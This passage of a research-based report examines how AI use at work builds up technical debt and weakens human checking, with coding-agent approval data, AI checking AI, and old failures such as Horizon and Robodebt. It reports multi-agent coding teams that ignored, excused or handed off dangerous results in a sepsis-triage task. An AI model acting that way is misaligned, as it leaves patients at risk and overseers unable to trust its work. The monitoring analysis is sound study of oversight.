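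Suppose an online shop's program calculates sales tax in five places: the checkout, quotes, invoices, refunds and monthly accounts. A careful programmer writes the calculation once and has all five use it. A hurried programmer, or an AI agent that hasn't looked at the rest of the program, writes it out five times. For illustration, say the shared version takes 60 minutes to write and 10 minutes to change, while the five copies take 20 minutes in total to write and 10 minutes each to change. The copies save 40 minutes this week. The first change to the tax rules cancels that saving, and each later change takes 40 minutes longer than it would with the shared version.

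Whoever updates the tax rate has to find all five copies. If they have a 95% chance of finding each one (again for illustration), they will miss at least one about 23% of the time. The shop then has a latent error as well as a debt, and it might refund customers at the old rate for months before anyone notices. Testing the copies on the day they went live would not have revealed the problem, because all five gave the right answer then.

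A debt like this can still be sensible. If the tax rules never change, the copies were the better option. Anderson and colleagues consider AI-written code relatively safe for prototypes, which teams expect to rewrite. They see more danger in using it in old systems already full of shortcuts, and on teams whose programmers lack the experience to notice when new code clashes with the rest.

Developers also told the researchers that debts persist because managers rarely approve time for repairs, so developers "sneak in" the work during other maintenance. In the researchers' economic model, performance rises briefly and then falls as neglected debt outweighs the gain. The interviews are good evidence of what developers worry about, but they can't show how often AI makes the problem worse.

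### 806 projects that adopted Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can change many files at once and test its own work. Developers can give it standing instructions in a special file, and GitHub records when that file first appears in a project. *Speed at the Cost of Quality?* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used these dates to identify 806 projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. The study matched these projects with 1,380 others that had no such file but used the same programming languages and had been similarly active over the previous six months.

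They then subtracted the change in the comparison projects from the change in the adopters over the same months, a method known as difference-in-differences. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as a holiday lull, but not of events that affected only the adopters. For example, a team might have both adopted Cursor and written a lot of complicated code because it had decided to rebuild its product.

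In the first month, projects that adopted Cursor added 281% more lines of code than they otherwise would have, or almost four times as many (He et al. summarise the range as three to five times). The increase was 48% in the second month, with no significant gain after that. Warnings stayed about 30% higher on average, and complexity about 42% higher. The complexity score measures how hard the code is to follow and rises, for example, when programmers put conditions inside other conditions. A company that evaluated Cursor after two months would have counted the whole gain in speed but missed most of the period in which the code was more complex.

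The paper's main estimate for complexity is 41.6%, or 40.7% in an earlier version. Its discussion gives a much lower figure, 25.1%, which matches none of the tables. He and colleagues also analyzed the same data with two other statistical methods.

| Average change after adopting Cursor | Main method | Two-way fixed effects | Callaway and Sant'Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | +82.7% | +53.6% |
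| Warnings | +30.3% | +18.5% | −10.5% (not significant) |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | +26.0% | −3.8% (not significant) |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) | +1.6% (not significant) | −0.3% (not significant) |

The result closest to 25.1% comes from two-way fixed effects, an older method that can be biased when projects adopt a tool at different times. The method named after economists Callaway and Sant'Anna avoids that bias by estimating the effect separately for each month's adopters and then averaging the estimates. This method shows no rise in warnings or complexity.

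He and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because the monthly groups were too small to give precise results and because the methods adjust differently for changes within projects. Imprecision alone can't easily explain the gap, because the 95% confidence intervals for complexity don't overlap. The interval runs from about −23% to +20% under Callaway and Sant'Anna, and from about +27% to +57% under the main method. He and colleagues advise caution about the results on code quality. However, the increases were larger in projects where people who had worked on Cursor's instructions made at least 80% of the changes, which supports a real effect.

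Duplicated code, the problem in the shop example, didn't rise significantly under any of the methods. But the checker usually doesn't flag repeated blocks shorter than about ten statements, so it would probably have missed five copies of a short tax calculation. Anderson and colleagues cite an analysis by the company GitClear that found an eightfold increase in duplicated blocks between 2020 and 2024. The analysis had no comparison group, and AI was only one of the things that changed in those years.

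### Why the gain in speed disappeared

If debt slows later work, it might explain why the adopters' gain in speed vanished. He et al. tested this by estimating how complexity and warnings affect the number of lines a project adds in the following month. In their model, lines added are proportional to complexity to the power −0.718, so doubling complexity cuts lines added by about 39%. The power for warnings is −0.588, so doubling them cuts lines added by about 33%.

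He and colleagues report these falls as 64.5% and 50.3%, but that seems to be an arithmetic slip, because those are the percentages by which lines added would rise if complexity or warnings halved.

With the corrected figures, a 42% increase in complexity would reduce lines added by about 22%, and a 30% increase in warnings would reduce them by about 14%. These reductions are large enough to matter to a company, but too small to cancel the gain from Cursor, which almost triples lines added in the same model. Complexity would have to more than quadruple to offset that gain. He et al. agree that technical debt probably isn't the whole explanation.

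The researchers think many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated when it struggled with harder work, and stopped using it. Some evidence supports this. In months when developers were still editing their instructions for Cursor, their projects continued to add more code than expected. But developers may also be more likely to edit these instructions when they are busy coding. Companies may see a different pattern, because an employer can require staff to keep using a tool that a volunteer would drop.

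If developers did stop using the tool, the result is still a problem for anyone who judges a tool by its first few months, because the extra speed ends but the code written with the tool stays in the project.

More code brings more warnings, whoever writes it. When He and colleagues accounted for each project's size and recent history, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity shrank to about 9%. They conclude that AI mostly speeds up an existing process: projects that write code faster also build up technical debt faster. The total debt still matters to a project's owner, since somebody has to maintain all the code. Whether the extra code is worth the extra debt depends on how useful that code is, which the study didn't measure.

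### What happened to the AI's own mistakes

Studies of whole projects can't show which lines the AI wrote. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 302,579 commits (saved changes to a program) labelled with the name of one of five AI tools. The commits came from 6,299 fairly popular GitHub projects and dated up to early 2026. The researchers ran automatic checkers on the code before and after each commit, and attributed any new problem on the changed lines to that commit.

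Most of the commits (91%) introduced no new issues, but the rest introduced 484,366. Almost nine in ten of these issues were "code smells", untidy patterns such as unused variables that make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. Another 6% could make a program fail, and about 5% were security risks.

The researchers then looked for each issue in the latest version of its project. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 22.7% were still there. This shows that some of the AI's mistakes remain in the code beyond the week they were added, but it doesn't show that AI writes worse code than people do, because the study has no comparison with human-written code. Liu and colleagues explain that programmers often use AI without leaving a record of it, so a supposedly human sample would probably contain AI-written code too. They also cite earlier research that found smells in human-written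 code can remain for a long time.

Older issues were about as likely to survive as newer ones.

| Age of the issue | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

If teams removed issues at a steady rate, the share still present would fall with age. The flat pattern suggests that the issues that disappear mostly do so within weeks, while the rest tend to stay. The comparison is rough because the age groups contain different projects and AI tool versions. An issue can also disappear without anyone fixing it, for example when a developer deletes the whole file. More than half of the issues were under three months old, so the data can't show how long they will last.

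AI also cleans up code. The commits removed 439,817 smells and added 432,748, a small net improvement. But they added about one and a half security risks for every one they removed, and they introduced more errors that can make a program fail than they fixed. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI handles repetitive tidying well but struggles with changes that require understanding the whole program. What people ask for may also matter, since requests to tidy a file are more common than requests to make it secure. Almost half of the commits came from the last three months of the data, so these results reflect much newer agents than the Cursor study does.

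### The work of fixing contributions

Before a project accepts a change, an experienced developer usually reviews it and may ask for corrections. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examines how this work changed after GitHub gave a limited group of people access to Copilot in June 2021. Copilot was then a simple assistant that officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. The study compares 1,660 Microsoft-owned projects in those languages with 1,095 in other languages, such as Java and C, over the year before the release and the year after.

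Projects in supported languages added 17.7% more lines of code and received 4.3% more pull requests than the comparison group. Rework, meaning further commits to a pull request after it is first submitted, rose by 2.4% for a given number of pull requests. The least active quarter of contributors made 43.5% more commits, while the most active quarter made 19% fewer and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests. A manager looking at total output would have seen growth and might have missed that the most experienced people were writing less.

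Xu and colleagues translate the percentages into about ten extra reviews and 164 fewer commits a year for each of these experienced contributors. Ten reviews seem far too few to account for 164 fewer commits, so something besides reviewing probably contributed, such as a move to other projects.

The rise in rework is also hard to interpret. Lines added grew faster than pull requests, which implies that the average pull request became roughly 13% longer, and longer changes tend to need more corrections. Rework could therefore rise 2.4% even if the quality of each line stayed the same or improved slightly. The researchers also couldn't see who was using Copilot, so they inferred it from the programming language. The tool they studied was far less capable than the agents of 2026.

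Another problem with treating rework as technical debt, as Xu and colleagues do, is that reviewers ask for corrections to keep poor code out of the project. A team that accepted every change without comment would record no rework and might build up far more debt. Rework measures part of the effort spent keeping faults out, but it doesn't count the hidden faults that reviewers missed.

### Can other developers maintain the code?

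A more direct test is to ask somebody else to change AI-assisted code. Borg, Hewett and colleagues did this in *Echoes of AI* (2025), an experiment with 151 people, nearly all of them professional developers. The first group added a feature to a web application, some with AI and some without. The researchers then randomly assigned the finished versions to new developers, who had to extend them without AI.

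In the first stage, developers using AI typically took about 31% less time. In the second, developers who inherited AI-assisted code were slightly faster than those who inherited code written without it, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The AI-assisted code also scored slightly higher on an automatic measure of maintainability, but that difference was statistically significant only when the original developer regularly used AI.

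This is the best evidence against the idea that AI-assisted code is bound to be harder to maintain, because the researchers timed the later work instead of counting warnings. But each person inherited one feature in one small application that a newcomer could read fairly quickly. In a large program, technical debt can build up over hundreds of changes by people who have never met, even if no single change looks bad. The developers also used assistants rather than agents, and someone who hands a whole feature to an agent may think less about how it works.

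The experiment and the Cursor study conflict less than they seem to. Borg and colleagues gave everyone the same feature to build, which left little room for extra code. The GitHub developers in the Cursor study could use the time they saved to write more, and most of the additional warnings appear to have come from the larger amount of code. If that explanation is right, a company could adopt AI without adding much technical debt, provided it didn't also use AI to make its software much bigger. But a metric that counts merged changes rewards teams for adding more code.

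### How warnings differ from failures

Most of the evidence of technical debt comes from static analysis, in which a checker reads code without running it and flags patterns that often cause trouble. The checker can flag harmless code and miss real faults. When Liu and colleagues examined 99 flagged issues by hand, they judged about 86% to be genuine, but even a genuine issue may never affect anyone.

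Two of their examples show how much the consequences can vary. In one project, Copilot wrote a command as fixed text, which was harmless, but the way it was written would let an attacker add other commands if a later change allowed outside input to reach that line. In another, Copilot replaced a number with a named value but never defined the name, so the program failed when it reached that point. A maintainer fixed it three weeks later. A dashboard that counted warnings would treat these two faults as equal.

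He and colleagues looked at the kinds of warnings that Cursor adopters received, using a convenience sample without a comparison group. New warnings about how programmers name things rose from about 12 to 33 per project per month. Warnings about faulty logic rose from 7.6 to 9.7, and those about security from 1.8 to 3.8. Warnings about outdated or poorly chosen programming functions fell. Most of the growth was in style and upkeep, but the more dangerous categories grew too. Style and upkeep problems can also cause serious harm. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million after a faulty update reactivated code it had stopped using years before.

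Checkers also miss faults that break no general rule. For example, a checker won't flag a tax rate entered as 15% when the law requires 20%. Finding that kind of mistake takes someone who knows what the program is supposed to do, and projects may have fewer such people if AI agents write most of the code.

Researchers haven't agreed on a better measure than these checkers. *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 sources on debt from AI-written code and found no standard benchmark and no measure designed for it. Only 31 of the sources were academic, and the rest were mostly blogs, forum posts and industry reports. The review also notes that tools for detecting debt often disagree about what counts as debt, so a different checker could have produced a quite different figure from the 30% in the Cursor study.

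Anderson and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Google's DevOps research team that comes closer to measuring real failures. In it, a 25% increase in AI use was associated with a 7.2% fall in delivery stability, which reflects how often new releases cause problems that need fixing. The report also linked AI use to better documentation and code review. Its data came from a survey of software professionals, so teams that used more AI may have differed in other ways, and the tools it covered are now two years old.

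To measure hidden faults properly, researchers would have to trace failures in working software back to the lines that caused them and compare AI-written lines with human-written ones of the same age. They would also have to wait, because only 15% of a year's faults in the invented ledger had surfaced by year end.

### Old faults that AI finds

AI can also reduce the number of hidden faults, because it can search old code much faster than people can. People will have introduced many of the faults it finds. Heartbleed, a flaw in software that protected passwords and card numbers on much of the internet, entered the code in 2011 and went unnoticed for years.

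The number of known software faults has grown sharply in 2026. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, from the technology site Clubic, reports more than 100,000 newly recorded vulnerabilities, which are faults an attacker could exploit, by mid-November. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and attributed the volume to language models, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*.

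These totals don't show that software is getting worse. A vulnerability enters the records when somebody reports it, which may be ten years after a programmer created it, so a surge in discoveries is weak evidence about the quality of this year's code. Some of the new entries may be faults in AI-written software, but the totals don't separate those from older faults.

They also don't show that software is getting safer, because the number of faults falls only when people fix them faster than new ones arrive. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. The true share could be higher, since some of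 the reports were probably recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws that the ledger didn't yet show as fixed. Still, anyone who judged the project by the number of flaws found would greatly overestimate how much safer it had made people.

Microsoft can assign paid engineers to repairs, but much of the world's shared software depends on volunteers, and checking even a false report takes up their time. Xu and colleagues recount that in January 2026 the maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws. They did so because large numbers of AI-generated reports had taken up their attention without revealing real problems.

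Delays in fixing flaws matter more if attackers can use the same kind of AI to find them. So far, the share of recorded vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which suggests that attackers aren't using most of the newly discovered flaws. But because the total number of recorded vulnerabilities has more than doubled, so has the number exploited.

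## Does human checking weaken as AI output grows?

Faults stay hidden in finished work when reviewers miss them, and reviewers tend to miss a larger share when errors are rare, when there is too much to check, and when they lack the skill to recognise a mistake. Researchers have measured a drop in detection within a single work session, but nobody seems to have followed the same reviewers through years of AI use. AI can do some of the checking, though it may miss the same errors people do.

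### The cases left to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the same problem in computer-controlled industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator remains responsible for rare and difficult cases but loses the everyday practice those cases require. When the operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the job requires more skill than normal.

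Watching the system is hard too. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a written log so they would pay attention, but people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

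Industrial plants often install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then ask the operator to judge whether its decisions are right. If the operator can't follow the reasoning, they can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. A manager who skims a long AI-written report is in a similar position, because it is much easier to tell whether the report reads well than whether its figures are correct.

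Bainbridge also saw why the trouble might take years to appear. The people who supervised the automated plants of the early 1980s still had skills from once running those plants by hand, which their successors would lack. A company that puts experienced staff in charge of checking AI could likewise see good results until those people leave.

The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice. The expense of that training is hard to defend when nothing has gone wrong for three years. Bainbridge's paper argues from earlier studies and does not measure how often operators fail for lack of practice, but its argument has held up. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend on technology and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies Bainbridge described remained.

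### Why a steady system gets less attention

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed.

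For some people the routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures. Some of them had a routine with low reliability, so a predictable system may make its users less watchful even if it isn't very good.

The effect disappeared when people only had to monitor, and they caught failures very efficiently regardless of how the routine behaved. This suggests that people had been shifting their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it, which is usually sensible. An employer who introduces AI and fills the time saved with other work creates the conditions in which complacency appeared.

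*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of studies. Complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't remove it. The review also covers automation bias, in which people follow a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. Training and instructions didn't prevent this bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. The review predates generative AI, but it suggests that telling staff to check the AI's work carefully would probably help little.

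### Attention, time and skill

Reviewers miss errors partly through complacency and partly because errors are rare. Suppose a lawyer checks contracts that an AI has drafted. If one draft in 20 contains a mistake, the lawyer finds one most days and keeps looking. If only one in 500 does, the lawyer can go weeks without finding any, and reading every clause starts to feel like a waste of time.

More drafts can weaken checking even if the lawyer stays alert. If the number of drafts doubles and the firm hires no more lawyers, each draft gets half as much review time.

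Reviewers can also miss errors because they lack skill. A lawyer who has never negotiated an indemnity clause could study a bad one for an hour and still approve it. The evidence that experienced professionals lose skill when they use AI is mixed, but newcomers who let AI solve their problems usually learn less from them. Lack of skill may therefore cause more missed errors as these newcomers make up more of the workforce.

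Reviewers may miss errors because they lack time, expertise or concentration, and these causes need different remedies. More reviewers would relieve the time pressure but do little for someone who can't recognise the error. Training would help that person but wouldn't stop an expert from losing concentration. A seeded-error test can measure how many errors reviewers catch, but a low score alone doesn't show why they missed the rest.

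### How escaped errors can triple while accuracy improves

The number of escaped errors in a period is

escaped errors = items × error rate × share missed

Suppose a team produces 1,000 items a month, 5% of them contain an error, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so 10 errors reach customers. The team then adopts AI and produces 2,000 items a month. Only 3% contain an error, but reviewers now catch only half of the errors, so 30 reach customers. The number of errors reaching customers has tripled, even though output has doubled and a smaller share of items contain errors.

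| Illustrative month | Items | Error rate | Errors present | Share caught | Errors caught | Errors escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| With AI, weaker checking | 2,000 | 3% | 60 | 50% | 30 | 30 |
| With AI, checking as good as before | 2,000 | 3% | 60 | 80% | 48 | 12 |
| With AI, escapes held at ten | 2,000 | 3% | 60 | 83% | 50 | 10 |
| With more accurate AI, weaker checking | 2,000 | 1% | 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 |

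A manager who tracked the errors that reviewers find would wrongly conclude that quality had improved a lot, because that number falls from 40 to 30, or from 4% of items to 1.5%. Reviewers can find fewer errors because the work is better or because the checking is worse, and the count doesn't show which.

To keep the number of errors that get through at ten, reviewers would have to catch about 83% of them, a slightly higher share than before AI. Under a looser standard that let missed errors grow in line with output, twenty could get through, and reviewers would need to catch 67%. The looser standard makes sense for a customer, who cares about the risk in their own item, but a company that has to repair every failure also cares about the total.

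Less checking can also be harmless. If AI cut the error rate to 1%, reviewers could miss half of the errors and still let only ten through. The harm from weaker checking therefore depends on how fast the AI improves compared with how fast the checking declines, so a company needs to measure both.

Lack of time alone could explain most of the drop in this example. Assume each minute of checking finds the same fraction of the errors still hidden in an item. If reviewers used to miss 20% of errors and now have half as long per item, they would miss the square root of 0.20, or about 45%. That would let 27 errors escape. To bring escapes back to ten, they would need about 11% more time per item than before AI. With twice as many items, that means about 2.2 times the original reviewing hours. The team could still benefit, but only if AI saves more drafting time than the extra reviewing takes.

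### What workers report about their own checking

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 tasks and said they had thought critically in 59% of them, for example by refining a request, checking an answer against another source or adapting it to their needs.

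People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task were less likely to report thinking critically about it. The odds roughly halved with each extra point on a five-point confidence scale. The odds rose by about 30% with each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task, and by about 36% with each extra point of confidence in their ability to judge the AI's output. If AI use gradually makes people trust the AI more and themselves less, both changes could reduce checking, but a one-time survey can't show whether that happens.

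The reasons people gave fit the three causes fairly well. Eighty-three people mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 44 mentioned lack of time, and 58 mentioned difficulty inspecting the AI's answer, often because they didn't know the subject. A sales representative said, "I must reach a certain quota daily or risk losing my job". That quota, an output metric, reduced checking by leaving little time to think about what the AI had written.

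Another 11 people said that checking wasn't part of their job. One wrote marketing pages with ChatGPT and left colleagues to verify them. This works well only if the colleagues check the pages rather than assume that the writer already has.

These are self-reports, and they don't show that any errors got through. Skipping a check can also be reasonable, and 55 people mentioned tasks they considered trivial. A cancer specialist's admission to Ehsan and colleagues, "I approve too quickly", is more worrying because it concerned treatments that can't be undone, though it is also a self-report.

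Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, compared people's confidence with their accuracy. They surveyed students and staff at a German institute of technology three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Daily AI use rose from 52% to 96%. Participants also attempted four maths problems and could consult ChatGPT. Accuracy was 95% on the easiest problem and 48% on the hardest, where the share of people who believed their answer was right was about 35 percentage points higher than the share who were right. Fewer people thought they could prove their answer than thought it was correct.

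The study shows that people can accept answers they cannot verify, but it does not show that AI made them worse at verifying. It had no group without AI, and people often overrate their answers to hard problems even without AI. Participants also joined and left between rounds. The accuracy figures for the first three problems are consistent with a group of 21 people, and the figure for the last problem with a group of 23, so the apparent decline may partly reflect a change in who took part.

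### Approving and interrupting coding agents

Coding agents record what their users approve, so researchers don't have to rely on users' memories. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which then asked permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. The figure rose above 40% as users gained experience, after roughly 750 sessions according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

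Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent before it stops), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and the higher interruption rate counts against the idea that experienced users simply stop paying attention.

Some of the increase in interruptions would happen even if users were no more watchful. Users who have turned approvals off have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad step, which they could otherwise have refused when the agent asked for approval. People who keep using the agent for hundreds of sessions may also differ from those who give up. And the interruption rate doesn't show how many mistakes users failed to stop.

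Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of all actions were irreversible. That limits the immediate danger, but the figure doesn't measure how many faults go unnoticed until it is too late to reverse them.

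Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work and approved the agent's commands. Partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

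This is much better evidence of weakening attention than a survey, because the experimenters knew that every command was dangerous. But it probably overstates how careless people are with their own work, because the testers were in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. Those who had already answered 50 requests may also have been the people who clicked fastest. Anthropic sells the agent and was explaining why it would ask users for fewer approvals, so it had an interest in the result.

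Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. This doesn't show that they check carelessly, since most of the commands are probably harmless. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Some of those rejections must reflect preference rather than a mistake in the plan, but the contrast still suggests that people pay more attention to a few important questions than to hundreds of small ones. If so, asking fewer, more important questions would be an easy way to improve checking.

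Approving a dangerous command usually causes harm that people notice quickly, such as a deleted database. The same habit would do slower damage if it carried over to reviewing finished code, where a fault can go unnoticed for years. The experiment didn't test whether it carries over.

### Can AI check AI?

Anthropic addressed this by having AI do the checking. In the same experiment, an automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its success rate stayed flat as sessions got longer. An AI reviewer can examine every item and doesn't get bored, so it largely solves the problems of attention and time.

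Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands the check blocked by mistake in this experiment. The 89% is hard to judge without that figure, because a check that blocked every command would have caught 100%. Anthropic's evidence from real use is encouraging but weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two methods, so they may have been doing different work.

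A second reviewer helps less when it misses the same errors as the first. In the earlier illustrative example, human reviewers let 30 of 60 errors escape. Suppose the team adds an AI reviewer that catches 60% of all errors. If its misses are unrelated to the human reviewers' misses, 12 errors escape. If it catches all 30 errors that people would have caught anyway and only 6 others, 24 escape. People may also check less carefully once they know that AI is checking. If their catch rate fell to 25% and the misses were unrelated, 18 errors would escape.

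Anthropic's figures suggest that the testers and the automatic AI check tended to miss some of the same dangerous commands. The check missed 116. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of these, but they caught only six, a shortfall that is unlikely to be due to chance. Some dangerous commands probably resembled harmless ones. Adding human approval raised the total caught from 937 to 943 out of 1,053, leaving 110 undetected. An expert who had seen fewer requests might have caught more of the commands the check missed.

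The overlap in errors could be greater when an AI model reviews work by another copy of itself. A model that wrongly takes a tax rate to be 15% will probably approve code that uses 15%. A reviewer that can look up the law or run tests has a better chance of finding the mistake.

Using AI reviewers also recreates Bainbridge's problem at the review stage. If they catch the routine errors, people see only the rare ones the reviewers miss, and someone still has to notice when the reviewers stop working properly.

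### Nobody's job in a team of agents

Adding reviewers doesn't help if each one assumes the overall result is someone else's responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that this can happen among AI agents. They compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

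In one task, agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much to prioritise safety over cost. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two other models.

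The researchers tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having the programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also told reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of these changes reliably closed the gap. A group chat helped with some models but not consistently.

Agents in teams tested the complete program less often than agents working alone, so they found fewer dangerous results. When they found one, they were less likely to try to fix it and more likely to ignore it, excuse it or leave it to another agent. Averaged across the models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. Once the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the difference shrank to about 4 points. People often want an agent to stay within its assigned task, but here that meant no agent took responsibility for the complete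 program.

The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and for one programmer to serve as safety lead, with authority to change any file. Having a safety lead without the document helped with most models. The document alone helped modestly, apparently by making the agents more cautious rather than making them test more.

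The results were less clear on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. The same remedy worked best, but diffusion of responsibility (the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others) consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, though it had the largest on the sepsis task. So a company can't assume that a team of agents that behaves well on one kind of work will behave well on another.

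The explanation is less certain than the remedy. An AI model judged from the agents' transcripts whether they had discovered or ignored a problem. It already had each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgments. The improvement in the final scores doesn't depend on those judgments. But safety and cost conflicted, so a low safety score partly reflects how a team chose between them, not only mistakes that a reviewer missed. And since every team used copies of one model, the experiments don't show whether a reviewer built on a different model would have caught more.

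## What do failures that surfaced years after deployment show?

Most studies of AI at work have lasted only months, but older technology has a longer record. Official investigators have reconstructed four failures in detail, involving a British accounting system, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, an American share-trading program and a French airliner. None was a modern AI system, but in each case people relied on automation whose results looked acceptable for years. In three cases, somebody noticed a problem long before the people in charge accepted it.

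### Post Office Horizon

In 1999, Britain's Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed managers called subpostmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for cash that Horizon showed as missing.

The Post Office's accounts could balance even when Horizon, its accounting system, was wrong, because many managers who couldn't explain a shortfall paid it themselves. The Post Office then had its money, and its books showed no sign of a fault.

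Asian Voice's *Post Office scandal* (2025) reports that Post Office managers were complaining of unexplained losses by the early 2000s, more than two decades before the public inquiry's findings. The Post Office usually blamed them. About 1,000 were wrongfully prosecuted, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*, and some went to prison.

A system's high success rate is weak evidence of what caused a particular shortfall. Horizon handled most transactions correctly, which may have made blaming the manager seem reasonable. Suppose bugs create a false shortfall in one of every 1,000 monthly branch accounts, and theft or carelessness creates a real one in one of every 2,000. With 12,000 branches, that makes 12 false shortfalls and six real ones a month. Two-thirds of the managers under suspicion would have done nothing wrong, even though the system got 99.9% of accounts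 right.

The High Court officially acknowledged Horizon's defects in December 2019, after 555 managers had sued. According to Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020), the judge found that Horizon was "not remotely robust" from 2000 to 2010 and only slightly more robust for several years after that. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists individual bugs and the years each occurred.

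About 20 years passed between installation and judgment, but some people inside the Post Office knew of the bugs much earlier. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, found that several senior people had known of bugs in the original version of Horizon but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", according to Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025).

The Post Office could have found signs of the problem in the first year by comparing unexplained shortfalls per branch before and after installing Horizon. A rise would have suggested a software fault, since many managers were unlikely to start stealing just because they had a new computer system. It could also have picked some branches at random, kept a separate record of their cash for a month, and investigated every difference from Horizon's figures.

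The bugs were latent errors, though an imperfect example, because the shortfalls were often visible within weeks. The cause of the shortfalls stayed hidden, and managers had little means of investigating it.

### Robodebt

In 2015, the Australian government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed people had received by understating their income. The scheme compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual tax records. If someone didn't supply payslips, it could divide their annual income evenly across the year.

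Averaging annual income across fortnights can create a debt that doesn't exist. For example, a woman might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half. Her annual income is $26,000, which averages to $1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. She therefore appears to have hidden $1,000 of income every fortnight while on benefits, even though she reported everything correctly.

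The government valued the scheme for its expected savings, and a false debt could count towards them as much as a real one, at least until somebody successfully challenged it.

The first warnings came before any notices went out. According to Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the official inquiry found that people knew from the start that the scheme was inconsistent with social security law. Once the government automated the process, recipients soon complained, and by early 2017 their complaints were national news.

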